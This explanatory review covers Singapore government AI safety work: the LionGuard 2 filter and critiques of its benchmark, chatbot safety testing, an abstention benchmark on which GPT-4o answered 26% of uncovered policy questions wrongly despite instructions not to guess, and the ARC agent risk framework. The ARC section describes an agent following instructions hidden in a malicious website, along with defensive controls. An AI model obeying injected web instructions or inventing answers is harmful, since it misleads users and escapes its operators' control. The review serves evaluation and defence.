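The same four people built the main test for LionGuard 2. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench ("rabak" is a local word for extreme), a set of 1,341 Singlish texts with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some texts are forum comments or requests based on them. One LLM wrote the rest, aiming for texts that five existing filters would misclassify, while another analyzed the filters' mistakes. A human reviewer then removed nonsensical texts.

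The benchmark covers false alarms as well as missed slurs. People in Singapore say they will "jump down MRT track" (the metro line) to express frustration, but most filters flagged this as a serious risk of self-harm.

The team compared filters by F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table adds two newer general filters that Chua and colleagues tested, and the calculated score of a filter that flags every text.

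| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Flagging everything | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

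Two tables in *LionGuard 2* are inconsistent about which column is Chinese and which is Malay. The order here matches the rivals' scores in *Lost in Localization*.

LionGuard 2 is well ahead of the other filters on Singlish, with an F1 score 24 points above OpenAI's. But 76.6% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 86.7, 1.4 points below LionGuard 2. A filter can therefore get a high F1 on this benchmark mostly by flagging readily. A real government chatbot would presumably receive mostly harmless messages, and a filter that flags readily would be a nuisance there.

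The fixed threshold is another problem. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found that the F1 of Llama Guard 3, another rival, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 on their own data. Some of LionGuard 2's lead may therefore come from a threshold that was too high for its rivals.

Two more features of RabakBench favour LionGuard 2. The same three LLMs labelled both the benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data. The benchmark's adversarial texts targeted mistakes by LionGuard 1, OpenAI's filter and three others, but not by LionGuard 2.

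LionGuard 1.1's results show that these F1 scores can be misleading. It scored higher than LionGuard 2 in Tamil, although its makers never trained it for that language. When the team added random misspellings and punctuation to the Singlish texts, LionGuard 1.1's F1 rose from 58.4 to 64.2, while LionGuard 2's fell by 1.5 points and OpenAI's by 11.8. Garbled text can't have made LionGuard 1.1 better at detecting harmful content, so it probably just flagged more of the text it could not interpret.

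LionGuard 2 may have a milder form of the same tendency to flag safe text. Among four general English benchmarks, it came first on the two that contain only unsafe prompts, SimpleSafetyTests and SORRY-Bench, but second and seventh of eight on the two that also contain safe texts. *LionGuard 2* also reports that for 10% of the Singlish texts in RabakBench, the model's overall output was "unsafe" but none of its category outputs were. The team argues that this errs on the side of caution and lets no harmful text through, but comparing the two kinds of output can't reveal harmful texts that both miss.

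### Tests with other texts

Native speakers wrote 391 test cases for the team in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including harmless requests that contain alarming words. LionGuard 2 had the best F1 in Chinese, at 85.0, and in Malay, at 81.4. It scored only 41.1 in Tamil, and Microsoft's Azure filter scored slightly higher over all the cases, at 74.2 to LionGuard 2's 72.7. These results are more convincing than the RabakBench scores because people wrote and labelled the cases, though the set is small and has no separate Singlish part.

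SEA-SafeguardBench is an outside test by Tasawong and colleagues from AI Singapore, Google and the Thai institute VISTEC. It scores models by PR-AUC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. LionGuard 2 averaged 70.2 on users' prompts, a little below OpenAI's 72.3. It scored higher than Google's Model Armor (64.6) and Microsoft's Azure filter (65.7) but lower than Google's ShieldGemma models, the better of which averaged 78.3. On LLM replies it averaged 56.4, the lowest of the models tested.

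LionGuard 2 wasn't designed for much of this. The benchmark has no Singlish or Chinese, and it includes Thai, Burmese, Vietnamese and other languages that the filter doesn't support. The weakness on replies is harder to explain this way, because it also appears in English, where LionGuard 2 scored 73.9 on general replies and Llama Guard 3 scored 92.1. This gap and the near tie on Llama 3's replies in 2024 suggest that training on forum comments and user requests prepares a filter better for what people type than for LLM replies.

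Largely the same researchers then built their own filter for the region (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026, *SEA-Guard*), training it on about 870,000 synthetic texts per language. On the parts of their benchmark about local culture, their largest version averaged 80.0 on prompts and 74.3 on replies, compared with 65.7 and 44.0 for LionGuard 2. The same team built the benchmark, and the results don't include Singlish, so the comparison doesn't settle which filter an agency in Singapore should prefer.

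### What the local data contributed

The best evidence for localization comes from a comparison in which only the training data changed. *LionGuard 2* reports an average F1 of 80.3 for the model trained on only the Singaporean comments, 45.3 for only the public English datasets, and 81.5 for both. If the English-only model used just the 3,776 English texts in the final set, the small amount of data could explain part of the 35-point gap, but probably not all of it.

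An early experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained Llama Guard 3, a model with eight billion parameters, on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, which raised its score on the Singlish part of RabakBench from 55.2 to 89.8. An early version of LionGuard 2 scored 85.8 on the same part and took a minute to train, compared with 16 hours for Llama Guard 3. So the data helped two very different designs, and most of it came from the collection Foo and Khoo made. This is stronger evidence for Foo's work than the 14-point lead, although the labels in RabakBench still give an advantage to anything trained this way.

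Translated comments were a poor substitute for local text. The team used an LLM to translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, then added the translations to the training data. F1 on the Tamil part of RabakBench fell from 50.9 with Singlish alone to 23.1, and training on translated Tamil alone gave 21.2. The final mix of Singlish and English reached 66.5 without any Tamil text. After reading the translations, the team suspects that the LLM either toned down the abuse or failed to understand it.

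### The cost of a closed embedding

LionGuard 2 depends on an embedding model that OpenAI controls. If OpenAI changes or withdraws it, GovTech will have to retrain the classifier and test it again. Every message also has to go through OpenAI's model first, so agencies lose one of the original LionGuard's main advantages, the ability to run the whole filter on their own machines.

The team chose this model because it did much better on RabakBench than five alternatives. On Singlish it scored 88.1, while the next best model, from Cohere, scored 64.2. The open model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B may deserve another look, because it scored 87.2 on the team's internal test, ahead of OpenAI's 77.0. Its reported RabakBench scores are far worse, but in Chinese, Malay and Tamil they are identical to the Cohere model's, which suggests a copying error.

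By June 2026, GovTech had added LionGuard 2.1 and LionGuard 2 Lite to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. LionGuard 2.1 has about 849,000 parameters, the same as LionGuard 2, and the lite version has 259,000. The model list on the page includes no scores for either. In a network this small, most of the parameters connect the embedding to the first layer, so the lite version probably uses a shorter embedding. If that embedding comes from an open model, agencies could again keep their messages on their own machines.

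## Testing government chatbots and agents before release

LionGuard judges one piece of text at a time. An LLM application also has a system prompt, documents and other filters, and changing any of them can change its replies. Goh and colleagues argue in *Measuring What Matters* that teams should test the finished application as well as the LLM inside it. They cite experiments in which LLMs became less safe after developers trained them further on harmless data, connected them to a document search or slightly changed the system prompt. Most published safety tests run on the LLM alone, so they miss these effects, as well as any filters that might block a bad reply before the user sees it.

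The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) makes a similar argument in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026), which covers a chatbot that combines Apertus, an open Swiss model, with World Bank documents. The evaluators conclude that the model's own documentation is not enough to judge the safety of the whole system.

### Choosing the harms

Goh and colleagues advise each organization to write its own safety taxonomy. A maker of aircraft parts may worry little about hate speech but a great deal about a wrong technical figure, while a company that runs a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. For the Singapore government, they chose three groups of harm:

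- Undesirable content, such as hate speech, can distress users and damage an agency's reputation.
- Specialized advice on legal, financial or medical matters can hurt people who act on it, and they may trust it more because it comes from the government.
- Political content can make the public service look partisan.

A filter like LionGuard helps only with undesirable content, so it would find nothing offensive to flag in a polite reply that recommended the wrong medicine or praised a political party.

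The team divided these groups further only where doing so would change what a developer does. For example, it separated medical advice from legal and financial advice so that the developer of a biology tutor could skip the medical tests.

Goh and colleagues also recommend focusing on present harms. They accept that existential risk matters for long-term governance but say it offers little practical guidance today, whereas a chatbot's bad medical advice can injure someone now. This focus is reasonable for a chatbot that can only write text about government services, but less convincing for agents. The later framework that Foo wrote with Khoo and Lee includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among its hazards.

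### The pilot on two chatbots

GovTech tried the approach on two chatbots that it was preparing for the public. It tested each one as a black box, sending prompts to the whole application and looking only at the replies. The same tests can therefore run on any chatbot, however its developers built it, but testers can't tell from a bad reply whether the system prompt, the documents or a filter was at fault.

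Judging the replies is harder than collecting them. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind, harmless reply would pass a moderation classifier, but the company may not want the chatbot to discuss the subject at all. They therefore suggest using refusal as a stand-in for safety. This is cautious, but it could score a flat refusal above a reply that directs someone in distress to a helpline.

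The safety score is the number of safe replies divided by the number of prompts. GovTech used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 intermediate ones, which it made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The totals imply 21 versions of each basic prompt, so the larger set mostly tests different ways of making the same requests. Scoring the sets separately was sensible, because the basic prompts would count for less than 5% of a combined score.

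According to Goh and colleagues, the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them, and the people responsible became more confident in the chatbots. Their account of the pilot doesn't include either chatbot's score, so readers can't tell how serious the problems were or how much the fixes helped.

They set no pass mark, because acceptable risk varies between applications, and suggest treating the first result as a baseline. Even a perfect score would not prove a chatbot safe, because LLM replies vary, the judge makes mistakes, and users will think of attacks that the test lacks. Even with no failures on 1,600 independent prompts, the true failure rate could be about 1 in 530. A poor score doesn't always rule out release, because something like a login requirement may discourage attacks. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every message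 would get 100%.

Goh and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations and multilingual prompts to future work. Both are significant gaps in Singapore, where a user might switch to Malay or keep pressing a chatbot over ten messages until it gives an unsafe answer.

After the pilot, GovTech began building Litmus to offer such tests to every agency. Teams can connect Litmus to the software that builds and releases their application, so they can more easily repeat the tests after a change.

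Companies now have similar advice in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates Singapore's media and telecommunications. IMDA worked on the guide with GovTech's experts and used lessons from tests by more than 30 companies.

### Testing whether a chatbot admits ignorance

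A chatbot that resists every attack in these tests could still invent an answer to an ordinary question. Many government chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a set of documents and gives them to the LLM to answer from. If the documents don't cover a question, the LLM may answer from what it learned in training, which could be wrong or out of date. For a question about visas or pensions, it would be safer for the LLM to decline to answer because it lacks the information, which researchers call abstention.

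Teams usually test for this by having an LLM write questions and then asking people to check whether the documents support each answer. In *Know Or Not*, Foo and colleagues avoid most of that work with a leave-one-out method:

1. An LLM splits the documents into single facts.
2. For each fact, an LLM writes one question and its answer.
3. Software discards questions that are too similar to others.
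4. The tester removes one question and its answer from the collection, then puts that question to the chatbot's LLM, which can use only what remains.
5. Another LLM judges whether the reply is an abstention. If it isn't, the judge compares it with the answer that the tester removed.

The method depends on each fact being the only source for its answer. If *A*ᵢ is the answer that comes from fact *F*ᵢ, then

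P(*A*ᵢ | *F*ᵢ) ≈ 1 and P(*A*ᵢ | *F*ⱼ) ≈ 0 for every other fact *F*ⱼ.

When this holds, the answer can't be worked out once *F*ᵢ is removed, so the tester knows in advance that the LLM should abstain. The judge then mainly has to recognize an "I don't know".

In one of the team's examples, the tester removes the fact about which Apollo mission lasted longest, leaves other facts about space missions, and asks the LLM which mission it was. The LLM correctly answers Apollo 17, but this still counts as a failure to abstain because none of the remaining facts support the answer. One correct guess gives little assurance about the next, because nobody knows exactly where an LLM's memory stops being reliable.

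### What GPT-4o did with 331 policy questions

Foo and colleagues used the method to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions about Singapore government policy. Of these, 135 are on immigration, 112 on the state pension system, 55 on driving rules and 29 on health insurance. They tested GPT-4o with three system prompts. The basic prompt asks for a citation, or the words "no citation" if no fact is relevant. The conservative prompt tells the LLM to rely only on the material provided and otherwise say "I don't know". The opinion prompt presents the material as somebody's beliefs and asks what that person would say, a technique that had kept LLMs closer to their sources in earlier research.

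They also varied the material, giving GPT-4o nothing, the whole remaining collection, or the five entries closest in meaning to the question. They call the last option basic RAG. The table shows their main percentages as numbers of questions.

| System prompt | Material provided | Declined | At least partly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 6 | 78 | 247 |
| Basic | Whole collection | 88 | 64 | 179 |
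| Basic | Five closest entries | 133 | 59 | 139 |
| Opinion | Five closest entries | 127 | 53 | 151 |
| Conservative | Whole collection | 163 | 42 | 126 |
| Conservative | Five closest entries | 201 | 43 | 87 |

With the conservative prompt and basic RAG, GPT-4o declined 201 questions and answered 130. About 43 of those answers were at least partly right and 87, or 26% of all questions, were mostly wrong despite explicit instructions not to guess. The conservative prompt did help, since the basic prompt with the same five entries produced 139 mostly wrong answers.

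That 26% applies only to questions that the documents don't cover. If these made up a tenth of what people asked a real chatbot, about 2.6% of all questions would get such an answer.

More material made GPT-4o less likely to decline. With the conservative prompt, it answered 168 questions when it had the whole collection and 130 when it had five entries. Perhaps a larger collection offers more related facts for building a plausible answer. With the whole collection, GPT-4o declined more questions under the opinion prompt than under the basic prompt (106 against 88), but with five entries it declined slightly fewer (127 against 133). Foo and colleagues write that the opinion prompt led GPT-4o to abstain 47.1% of the time when it had no material, but their results table has no such run, and they explain elsewhere that this prompt can't work without material.

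The counts of declined questions are more reliable than the grades. GPT-4.1, the judge, was wrong about abstention in only four of the 338 replies that the team had labelled by hand. On the 206 answers it graded, it agreed with the human labels 86% of the time and failed 12 of the 49 acceptable answers. Under the grading instructions, an answer is "mostly wrong" if it has even one factual error or leaves out a condition that could change what the user does.

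### What the results leave uncertain

GPT-4o's refusal rate varied across the four policy areas. With the conservative prompt and basic RAG, it declined 84% of the questions on driving, 69% on health insurance, 58% on immigration, and 51% on pensions. Foo and colleagues suggest that LLMs are least certain when a subject is either simple and general or complex and specialized.

How the team prepared the questions may explain the pattern better. The team split documents into facts only for driving and health insurance. The immigration and pension questions came straight from government FAQ pages, where entries often overlap, and the pension FAQs were so repetitive that the team filtered them more strictly. The entries left in the collection may therefore have contained part of the missing answer, which would make answering less of a mistake. The finding that GPT-4o was most accurate on health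 insurance, at 50%, is weaker still, because it rests on only eight answers, four of them acceptable.

A bigger limitation is that every question in these runs had its answer removed. A chatbot that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect abstention rate. An agency would also need to ask the same questions with the facts left in and count how often the chatbot wrongly declined to answer. Foo and colleagues don't report such a run, so PolicyBench can't show whether the conservative prompt makes a chatbot less useful.

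The team tested whether an agency could catch wrong answers after an LLM had written them. They gave GPT-4o's answers to a version of Google's Gemini that could search the web but didn't have the correct answers. Gemini passed 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual, rejected only 21%, and marked the rest uncertain. When it rejected an answer, it was right 99% of the time.

A pass from Gemini was weak evidence that an answer was right. The published percentages imply that about 74% of all the answers it checked were mostly wrong, as were 66% of the ones it passed. Some of that 66% may have been true but incomplete, which would give a fact-checker no reason to reject them. Either way, a web search would not have protected users from most of the bad answers.

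### Scores for newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GovTech has since tested newer models on the same 331 questions with the conservative prompt. In the August 2026 results on GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, the models' RAG scores averaged 58% and ranged from 24% to 70%.

An older version of GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* site defines this score as the average of four numbers: the abstention rate and the share of answers that are at least partly right, each measured with two ways of supplying material. The score is therefore not an abstention rate. GPT-4o's results from *Know Or Not* would average about 40% on that formula, so newer models seem to do better, but the comparison is rough because GovTech's current site describes the four parts differently.

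The formula can also favour the riskier model. Suppose one model declines 95% of the questions and gets 20% of its answers right, while another declines 70% and gets half of its answers right. The second scores higher, 60% against 57.5%, but gives about 50 wrong answers where the first gives about 13. An agency choosing a model should look at the number of wrong answers as well as the average.

GovTech also tests whether models refuse harmful prompts from RabakBench. It gives each model the system prompts of four imaginary applications, including a physics tutor and a writer of job advertisements, and in this test it counts a safe redirection as a refusal. The average refusal rate is 87%. The model with the lowest refusal rate on the leaderboard, 76%, has one of the highest RAG scores, 69%, while the model with the lowest RAG score refuses 89% of harmful prompts. A model's ability to refuse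 harmful prompts and its ability to decline questions it lacks the information to answer appear to be different skills, so an agency needs to test both.

### Assessing agents by what they can do

With an agent, a mistake can do damage before anyone reads it. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework is a method for deciding which safeguards an agent needs. GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the project's website, dates it to July 2025, and Khoo and colleagues described it in a paper that December. They trace risks to three sources:

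- Components are the LLM, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
- Design covers how agents work together, what each may access and how people monitor them.
- Capabilities are the actions that the system can take by itself, such as running code, making payments or searching the internet.

Every agent has components and a design, which carry a common baseline of risks, and each capability adds more. Khoo and colleagues prefer to list capabilities rather than tools because tools change too quickly. Many products search the web and carry much the same risks, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can let an agent both read and change code.

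Each entry in their risk register combines a source, a type of failure and a resulting harm. An agent can fail by itself, an attacker can manipulate it, or one of its tools can malfunction. The register links each risk to technical controls, which come in three levels: those a team must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and extra ones for high-risk systems.

One of their two examples is an imaginary research agent that plans its work, talks to the user and searches the web. The register lists 38 risks that could apply to it. One is that the agent follows instructions hidden in the text of a malicious website. The source of this risk is the capability to search the internet, and the failure is manipulation by an outsider.

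The company in the example rates this risk 4 out of 5 for impact, since the damage could spread beyond the agent, and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done this elsewhere and need no access to the company's systems. Its thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so the risk requires controls. The register lists three: a guardrail that detects prompt injection, a step that cleans web text before it enters the prompt, and a search service that returns structured results so that the agent doesn't have to scrape web pages. After the company rates all 38 risks, 10 remain, with 17 controls between them.

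The other example is an agent that writes and installs web applications. It has more capabilities and its owner sets a lower threshold for likelihood, so 25 of the 48 risks count as relevant. As intended, the method applies more scrutiny to a more powerful agent.

Using separate thresholds could, however, mean overlooking a rare disaster. In the research example, a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would fall below the cutoff, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would stay above it. Both examples are hypothetical, and Khoo and colleagues leave checking the risks and controls against evidence to future work.

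### The national framework for agents

Singapore's national guidance on agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), draws on ARC. IMDA adapted the framework's diagram of an agent's parts from material by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, the AI company Anthropic and ARC. IMDA gives only sample controls and refers readers to ARC and the Cyber Security Agency for fuller lists. It also lists ARC in its further resources under both risks and technical controls.

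ARC is only one of many sources for IMDA's framework. Much of the framework covers who is responsible for an agent, when a person must approve its actions and how to train its users, and IMDA relies mainly on other sources for these subjects. IMDA also tells organizations to consider whether an agent's actions are reversible, which Khoo and colleagues do not list among their criteria for rating impact. This addition is useful because a deleted record may be much harder to restore than a badly scheduled meeting is to change.

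The link could give the GovTech team's work a wider audience. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, write that Singapore's framework appears to be the only formal one specifically for agentic AI. IMDA updated it on 20 May (*Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, IMDA used responses from more than 60 organizations and added more than ten examples of real deployments, which provide evidence that ARC's imaginary agents can't.
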